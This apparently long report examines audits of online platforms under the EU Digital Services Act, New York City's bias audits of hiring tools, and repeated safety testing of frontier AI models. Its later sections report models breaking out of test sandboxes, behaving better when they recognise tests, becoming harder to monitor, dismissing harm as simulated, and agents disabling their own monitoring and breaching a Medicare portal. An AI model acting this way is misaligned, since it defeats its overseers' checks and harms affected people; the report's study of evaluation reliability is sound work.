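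The regulation requires auditors to set a "materiality threshold", the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect their conclusions, but doesn't give a number. EY, which audits Google, fails a control if it was well designed and working for less than 95 per cent of the audit period, or if the actual or projected error rate was more than 5 per cent. EY can also fail a control for a serious problem that the percentages don't capture.

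Five per cent of a year is about 18 days. The lender whose officers stopped reading loan refusals in April would fail by a wide margin, because its control did not operate for nine months. If the officers had skipped their reviews for only two weeks, the lender would stay within the time limit, but it might still fail on errors if those weeks were unusually busy.

Auditors use samples, which can be small, to check whether a service is within the 5 per cent error limit. EY looked at 30 decisions on reported content at Google and found that two of the notices didn't explain how to challenge the decision. That is an error rate of 6.7 per cent, so the result was negative. One error would have been 3.3 per cent, within the limit. If an auditor fails any service with two or more errors in a random sample of 30, a service with a true error rate of 2 per cent would fail about 12 per cent of the time,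 and one with a true rate of 10 per cent would pass about 18 per cent of the time. A change of grade from one year to the next may therefore be due to chance in the sampling.

EY uses judgment when it applies the limits. From January to May 2025, some users of the Google Play app on Android couldn't report illegal e-books and audiobooks because somebody had turned the option off by mistake. The problem lasted far longer than 18 days, but EY graded the obligation "positive with comments" because people could still report these items through other apps and a web form. Google restored the option in June.

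### How many of Google's failures were repaired?

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what followed an audit by EY, which covered June 2024 to May 2025. EY reached conclusions on 352 obligations across Google's five services, and 21 of those conclusions were negative. Google reports that it had fixed the problems behind 18 of the 21 by the time it replied.

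| Negative findings | Number | Had EY checked the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired by the end of the audit, dating from the first audit | 9 | Yes |
| Repaired by the end of the audit, new | 2 | Yes |
| Reported as repaired later | 7 | No |
| Still open | 3 | No |

The nine old findings are the best evidence that these audits lead to repairs. An outside auditor found a failure, Google repaired it, and the auditor confirmed the repair a year later. This doesn't prove that the audit caused the repair, since the Act already required Google to comply and the Commission could have fined it. But an auditor's dated, public finding at least makes it awkward for a company to leave a failure unrepaired.

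These nine counted as negative again in the second year because the second audit period began on June 1, 2024, months before the first round of reports came out. Under EY's time limit, a control that was still failing after the middle of June failed for the year, however well Google repaired it afterwards. Google objects that the rules treat a repaired failure like an open one. The objection is reasonable, because a reader who sees only "negative" can't tell whether a company took two months to act or did nothing.

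Google Maps shows how an auditor can give more useful information. Its terms of service for business customers were available in only three EU languages until April 27, 2025, and in all 24 from the next day. EY tested the new versions and recorded that they complied from April 28. That tells a reader when the failure ended and who confirmed it. (The overall finding stayed open because another document was still missing in two languages.)

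The only evidence for the seven later repairs is Google's own account. Three concern the notices that didn't explain how to challenge a decision. Google attributed the omission to human error, so it updated its guidelines, informed the teams and improved its quality checks. These changes might work, but a company that hadn't found the underlying cause would also issue new guidelines. Checking a new sample of 30 notices would provide better evidence of whether they worked.

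The other four findings concern slow responses to trusted flaggers. YouTube had not prioritized three of the ten notices that EY tested. It told EY that it had improved the process in March 2025, so EY recommended no timeframe, though EY had not tested the new process. The reply template has a field for explaining why each measure will lead to compliance, and for this one Google wrote "N/A". At Maps, Play and Shopping, Google repaired the fault that had delayed one notice. It counted the findings as repaired while it was still planning the wider process review that EY had recommended.

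Google had repaired 86 per cent of its negative findings by its own count, and 52 per cent counting only the repairs EY had checked. The remaining repairs cannot be checked until the next audit, and the timing problem could recur. If the third audit period started in June 2025, the notices that Google corrected at the end of August were faulty for a quarter of that period.

EY recommended that Google resolve the three open findings by the end of February 2026. All three concern terms and conditions. For example, 23 YouTube documents were missing in two official languages. Google's commitment was partly conditional, because YouTube would assess the documents and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate". YouTube could therefore decide that little is necessary.

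### X declines its auditor's advice and hires another

According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks, but didn't produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, and had not considered that leaving the posts up might create risks.

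X declined to carry out these recommendations. It pointed out that the Commission was already investigating it, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The Act allows a platform to refuse if it explains why, so the refusal was not in itself a breach. Albert accepts that the Commission might read the duties differently, but considers this a weak excuse for rejecting all the findings. Many of them were basic. For example, X didn't need to know the exact meaning of "systemic risk" to produce a document it said it had.

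For the second round, X hired a different firm, BDO. X (2025) reports in its reply to the audit that BDO gave no conclusion on ten obligations under investigation, including the risk duties that FTI had found X to be breaching. BDO stated that its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without those ten. FTI's negative conclusions on risk were therefore not repeated in the second audit, although no auditor had found that X had repaired the failures.

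Albert suspects that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold judgement. The timing fits, but doesn't prove this. AliExpress also changed auditors, the Act doesn't require companies to keep the same one, and some EU rules for other audits require rotation to protect independence. Whatever X's motive, the change weakened follow-up on earlier findings. The regulation could have required a new auditor to report on each of its predecessor's open findings, but it only tells auditors to consider information from earlier audits when they assess risk.

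BDO also examined only the design of X's processes for 14 obligations, because it observed no case that required X to use them. One of these is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size had no such user in the more than ten months the audit covered, and X didn't address this in its reply. The grade of "positive with comments" shows that X had a process on paper, but not whether it works.

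### Should auditors stop when regulators investigate?

BDO said it withheld its conclusions because it hadn't seen the evidence behind the Commission's proceedings, which suggested that X might be in breach. Without that evidence, it couldn't identify all the risks or design suitable tests. EY gave a similar reason for reaching no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations in the first round. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability, because a firm that approves a platform could look negligent if the Commission later fines the platform.

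The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel rejects the auditors' argument in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, pointing out that the Act contains no exception for obligations under investigation. If the concern were confidential information, the platform could remove it from the public version. EY also could not blame a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI's work at X shows that an audit is possible during an investigation.

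The possibility of unseen evidence of a breach is a good reason for auditors not to declare that a platform complies, but a much weaker reason not to report a breach they can document from the platform's own files. An auditor could also publish its tests and results and withhold only the final grade, which would give platforms and regulators something to follow up the next year.

The practice also produces inconsistent results. BDO responded to the open investigations by giving X a negative overall opinion, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion on those services. Investigations are also slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. One reason for the fine was that X's public database of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to use. BDO had withheld its conclusions on that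 database three months before the fine. The Commission was still investigating X's risk assessments when it imposed the fine.

### How auditors examined the algorithms

KPMG counted no failures on recommender systems in the second round. The obligations in that category require platforms to give users information and a choice, so a platform can describe its algorithm accurately, offer that choice, and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers.

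In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors tested algorithms in the first round of audits. They compared the auditors' methods on three subjects, using EY's public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok.

| Subject | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users change how the recommender works? | EY compared outputs before and after changing the settings | EY confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | KPMG couldn't establish whether the options had worked all year |
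| Do minors see ads based on profiling? | EY reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | EY accepted the age that users had stated; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | KPMG gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an investigation |
| Do ads target sensitive traits, such as health? | Advertisers can choose only from a list of permitted categories | Advertisers are responsible for their data by contract | Software blocks ads that use forbidden keywords |

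Auditors' methods differ so much that their results aren't comparable. For example, checking that a settings menu exists is a far weaker test than checking that the settings change what people see. The weaker test can also lead to a better grade, which gives auditors who expect this a reason to look less closely. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while other platforms got positive conclusions on evidence that Solarova and colleagues consider no better.

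Several of the tests also check a rule instead of its effect. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. An auditor can't tell whether this happens from a list of permitted categories or a contract.

Solarova and colleagues argue that traditional audits can't detect an algorithm that becomes less compliant over time, because they examine it at one moment. This applies to tests such as one look at a menu, but not to the whole audit, since EY's 95 per cent limit covers the full year. At TikTok, the recommender had changed repeatedly during the year, and KPMG couldn't get enough evidence about every change.

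Solarova and colleagues recommend "algorithmic auditing", in which software imitates users and records what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, have both watch the same football videos, and check every week whether either account is shown football ads. Solarova and colleagues work on such methods, so they are not neutral. Small choices about how the simulated users behave can also change the result. But repeated tests would produce evidence from the whole period, which a yearly inspection of documents can't.

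The study covers only four reports from the first round, and the researchers couldn't see the confidential versions, which may describe more thorough tests. But the auditors' statements support its main point. In the YouTube report that Holznagel quotes, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

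### Benchmarks that the platforms wrote

The Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them, so somebody has to turn them into criteria. EY left this to its client, Meta. Under their contract, Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms, and EY would not give legal interpretations. Meta decided that "timely" handling of a complaint on Facebook meant within 72 hours. It also decided that users post illegal content "frequently" once they have done so seven times in a year, after which Facebook blocks them in the country concerned for 24 hours.

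A platform can pass an audit by meeting its own definitions while falling short of the law. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember a user's choice of a feed without profiling, so the profiled feed came back. EY didn't raise this, and Holznagel suggests that's because EY had never worked out what the "option" required by the law had to include.

The audits of systemic risk were similarly cautious. A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Albert reports that at least three first-round auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this. None of the three identified a particular feature that the platform should have assessed. Recommendations like these will usually lead a company to improve its policy documents, which is much easier than withdrawing a popular feature.

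Publication partly makes up for this. Before the audits, outsiders didn't know that Facebook's limit was seven posts. Now a regulator or a campaign group can argue that it should be three. The Commission has also begun to supply its own benchmarks, including guidelines on protecting minors issued in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* expected auditors to use them in the third round, along with new rules on researchers' access to data and a code of conduct on disinformation.

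### The third round

Platforms began to publish the third round of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers those available on December 1. Some were still missing, so there are no totals yet to compare with KPMG's figures. Most companies now measure their protection of children against the Commission's guidelines, which they didn't do a year earlier. They also now treat generative AI as part of almost every kind of risk, rather than as an emerging threat. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

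The third round also includes a failure that continued after an audit. FTI found that Pornhub was not complying with its duty to protect minors, for the second year in a row. EU officials want the site to verify the age of all its users. Pornhub refuses because it says this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI considered and rejected these arguments.

Pornhub disagrees with its auditor about what the law requires, and another audit is unlikely to resolve that disagreement. Age checks could also drive away many of its visitors. Google's missing translations and late notices, by contrast, were cheap to fix, and nobody defended them. For failures like Pornhub's, the audit is mainly useful as evidence for the Commission, which can order changes. The Commission has become more willing to impose penalties, including a €550 million fine on AliExpress over illegal,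 unsafe or counterfeit products.

### New York's audit of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, is much narrower. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs or promotions in the city, if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

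The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. It is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants and recommends some of them for an interview. The example uses four groups, though a real audit covers more:

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
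| Black men | 150 | 60 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 114 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.65 |

The law requires ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity as well as for each separately. In the example, the combined ratios are needed to show that Black women do much worse than everyone else. The ratio is 0.85 for all women compared with all men and 0.84 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants, and neither looks alarming.

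Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a recommendation. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate, but the published ratio is still 1.00.

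Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that employers must meet, although under a long-standing federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is generally treated as evidence of a harmful disparity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has told employers that the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results. An employer whose ratio for Black women fell from 0.90 to 0.65 could publish the new figure and keep using the tool for another year without explaining the fall, repairing the tool or having anyone check a repair. The law's penalties, which start at up to $500 for a first violation, are for missing audits, summaries and notices.

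Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use a published ratio as evidence in court. This gives employers a reason to improve a biased tool, but also a reason not to publish. They have some room to avoid publishing because they decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists a decision. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results on only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might not be using a covered tool.

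### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how the city department had looked for violations. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

The two counts cover slightly different things, because the auditors counted only "potential" violations, since the Comptroller doesn't decide whether a company has broken a city law. But the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. Both reviewers looked at the same companies under the same rules, so most of the difference probably comes from how carefully they looked. From the department's figure alone, a reader would have concluded that about 97 per cent of the companies complied.

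The department relied largely on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in the law's first two years. That low number is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them and are even less likely to find out if the employer has failed to give notice. People who did want to complain could also have trouble reaching the department. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach it.

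The Comptroller recommended better handling of complaints and more active checks on employers, and the department agreed with most of the recommendations. Like Google's new guidelines, this agreement is a promise of repair. The two offices could easily test it by repeating the Comptroller's method, separately reviewing another 32 companies and seeing whether their counts are closer this time.

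## What do repeated tests of frontier models show, and when do the tests stop working?

Repeating a check reveals change only if the check stays the same. A reviewer can do this fairly easily with New York's employers by reading their websites the same way every year. Frontier models are harder to follow because developers release new ones every few months, and a test written for one model may be too easy for the next.

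Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking. A higher score on these tests means that existing safeguards may no longer be enough, even if the model has also become more useful to its customers. Evaluators also test the safeguards themselves and measure how often a model oversteps the limits people have set for it.

### Who tests the models, and when

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in November 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Its tests cover hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

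Testing successive models in a similar way can reveal a trend. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system was still vulnerable. The testers may also have become faster with practice, in which case the safeguards improved by more than this figure suggests.

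The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Department of Commerce gave it that name in June 2025; it was previously the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do on their own, especially whether they could take over AI research. Developers also run many tests themselves and publish the results in a "system card" with each new model.

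A new release usually triggers testing. In June 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 even though it already had more capable models. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Testing only the most capable models would have missed this increase.

Developers largely decide whether outsiders get to test a model. The Frontier Model Forum says its members bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, then its most powerful model, without submitting it to AISI. Only US organisations had access. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so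 its series has a gap. If AISI finds a difference between those two models, its own results can't show which update caused it.

### What outside evaluators get to see

METR's access varied across three successive Mythos models. In June 2026, it tested Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

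For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. The benchmark scores gave METR a broader view than 38 tasks could, but made it more dependent on the developer's measurements.

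An evaluator can check such figures by rerunning some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this may require a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. It also notes that evaluators have no common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare.

Developers may also have some control over the published text. METR wasn't paid for its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. Anthropic could also have redacted or blocked a separate review of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic did neither and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

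### After the release

METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 in November, but its observations dated from September 23 and concerned an early snapshot of the model. Pre-release testing often has this limitation because developers may keep changing a model while outsiders examine it.

Changes after release may not trigger new outside tests. METR's summary on Mythos 5 gives no date for retesting it. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 involved no new model, so a programme that tests only new models would have missed them. An evaluator with ordinary customer access could rerun its tests every month, but only on the public version with its safeguards on.

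Neither AISI nor METR can order a developer to repair a model, and AISI's trends report makes no policy recommendations. Governments have other powers. Jones reports that the US Department of Commerce raised concerns in summer 2026 that users could bypass the guardrails on an earlier generation of Mythos, and that the Trump administration banned its export. The government later restored access. An export ban puts strong pressure on a developer, but unlike a certifier's suspension, it has no standard procedure for confirming a repair.

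Developers usually decide for themselves what result would require stronger safeguards. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2, and graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model stayed below Anthropic's threshold but asks what score would have crossed it. Without a number set in advance, a developer can dismiss each small rise, even if the rises add up to a large one.

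### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. This can happen quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A more capable successor could hardly score higher on either.

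Saturation also makes a decline harder to see. Suppose an update cuts a model's odds of solving each task by two-thirds. If the model solved half the tasks on a test before the update, its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, and its score drops from 50 to 25 per cent. If it solved 99 per cent, its odds fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and its score drops only to 97 per cent. On a 100-question test, that is two more mistakes, which could easily be chance.

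By early 2026, METR's best-known measure no longer gave precise results for frontier models. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress if time horizons double every four months.

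Besides saturation, the estimates are weakened by uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, a model's horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 12 hours could become 5 or 28. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single value, which is a problem for a safety rule that takes effect at a specific horizon of, say, 24 hours.

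Equal steps on the time-horizon scale don't represent equal improvements. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden jump in measured horizon might partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

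In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks can test more capable models, but they are harder to calibrate. Paying several experts to spend a month on the same task is expensive, so evaluators have to guess more of the human times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

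### The same benchmark with a different set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which players work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

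Most of the rise is still real progress. Models went from under 1 to 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up in eight months, and the adapted set-up added the other 29.7 points. The choice of set-up matters more in comparisons between companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That is 21 points below OpenAI's 100 per cent on the adapted set-up, but almost 9 points above OpenAI's 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

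The adapted set-up isn't cheating. MindStudio, a software company, argues that the one OpenAI used for an earlier Astra model may reflect real use if products such as ChatGPT also preserve the model's reasoning between steps. But it objects to OpenAI's launch chart, which compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

Which set-up is better depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a model could help a criminal, an evaluator should use the most effective set-up available, because a criminal would too. To measure change over time, the evaluator should keep the set-up fixed. Publishing both results avoids having to choose. OpenAI used the same generic set-up for every model when it tested how often Astra and its competitors caused unintended harm on a computer, leaving out protections that its own products normally include. This made the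 comparison fairer, but it didn't test the system that customers use.

### Good scores and real work

A benchmark can be a poor guide to useful work even if its set-up stays the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

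A company that replaced Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra because of that index would expect no change in quality. But if its work resembled Epoch's, its results would get noticeably worse while the index stayed flat, so the index would no longer measure what the company chose it to measure.

Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed at the lender or a hospital. But the models' weaknesses help to explain the gap, as they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. Benchmarks often leave out this kind of judgement because software can't score it easily. METR's newer tasks produced a similar result. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

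*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap in data from AI companies. Naam took benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores on a general index into task lengths, and the companies' own tasks differ from METR's. Even so, developers and regulators should be wary of using such estimates to predict what a model can do at work.

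### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to break the rules. Anthropic runs its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be closed off, and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates:

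| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but the fall from 39 per cent is large. The newer models break this rule far less often in this test, but the result doesn't show how often they would break it in ordinary use, because they might behave better when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

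Suppose a model suspects a test in 92 per cent of the sandbox scenarios and never breaks the rule in them, but acts like Mythos 5 in the other 8 per cent. Its measured rate would be 0.08 × 39 per cent, or about 3.1 per cent. That matches the result for Mythos 5.2, even though this model breaks the rule as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test.

There is also evidence against this explanation. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic has. An investigator examines the model's internal workings, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 per cent of audit transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 had behaved perfectly in 43 per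 cent of the sandbox scenarios and like Mythos 5 in the rest, its rate would have been about 22 per cent. On that assumption, test recognition explains less than half of the fall. But the audit and the sandbox test use different scenarios, and the sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in a separate set of cyber tests because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested.

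Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often models recognise a test but gives little or no estimate of how this affects their behaviour. An evaluator could estimate the effect by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenario. If the model misbehaved in 3 per cent of runs of each version, that would be reassuring, though less so if it recognised both as tests. If it misbehaved in 3 per cent of the less realistic runs and 15 per cent of the more realistic ones, that would suggest that the usual test makes the model look better behaved than it is.

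Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed who the model believed it was talking to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so evaluators can't rely on the reasoning to tell them whether a model has recognised someone. AISI tracks several of the properties that make models possible to monitor across successive pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

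When a model recognises a test, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad results do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified harmful actions by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people affected were simulated. It also frequently took such actions in situations where, when asked directly, it said they would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real. A model that dismisses harm as simulated on invalid grounds in a test could do the same in deployment.

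### Replacing a test without losing the series

Evaluators can't keep the same tests forever, but they can make changes in a way that preserves the comparison. In this invented example, an evaluator gives models better software tools in June and introduces a harder test at the same time:

| Model | Old test, January | Old test, June | New test, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, never updated | 60% | 68% | 22% |
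| Winter model | 90% | 93% | 41% |
| Summer model | Not yet released | 97% | 63% |

The reference model hasn't changed, so its 8-point rise must come from the new tools or from chance. The winter model gained 3 points in the same way, so the summer model leads it by 4 points on the old test, not the 7 that a comparison with January would suggest. The evaluator shouldn't subtract 8 points from every new score, because the tools helped the two older models by different amounts.

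The reference should be a model whose files the evaluator holds, since a supplier can change or withdraw a hosted one. The evaluator will eventually need to replace it, and should add the newer reference before the old one scores close to zero on every new test, because scores that low show little about whether the test has changed.

Running both tests at the same time links the old series to the new one. If the evaluator had dropped the old test in June and tested only the summer model on the new one, its chart would have fallen from 90 to 63 per cent, and a reader might think that the models had got worse. The old test shows that they had not, and the new one shows that they had improved by more than the old test could measure.

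Once a task is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. An evaluator can check for this by keeping some tasks secret and comparing the results. If a model solves 95 per cent of the public tasks and 70 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, its public score is probably inflated. But to test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the secret tasks to the developer's computers, so it needs a promise that the developer won't keep them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

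A retirement rule sets in advance when evaluators will stop relying on a test. For example, a developer might stop using a hacking test as evidence that a model is safe once any model scores above 90 per cent, or once the margin of error includes the danger threshold. If the developer decides only after seeing the results, it can retire a test because it dislikes them. It can still run a retired test after each update as a quick check for large drops in score.

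These remedies make scores comparable, but making a test more like real work requires people to keep writing new tasks and having experts grade the answers, as Epoch did.

### What incident records add

Evaluators can also learn from what happens outside planned tests. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, recommending that evaluators sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, and developers can combine sampling with planned tests. OpenAI already runs fixed tests and monitors its models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

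By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

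In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was a failure of the controls around the model, so a benchmark score couldn't have revealed it. For about three months, the organisation responsible for the portal couldn't investigate the breach or check whether anyone had fixed its cause. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, will generally give providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident.

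The 19 cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the number of tasks the agents performed is missing. The number of published cases can rise because agents behave worse, more people use them, or the company searches more carefully. The concentration of cases in May and June is just as hard to interpret, because agents may have improved since then or later incidents may not have come to light yet.

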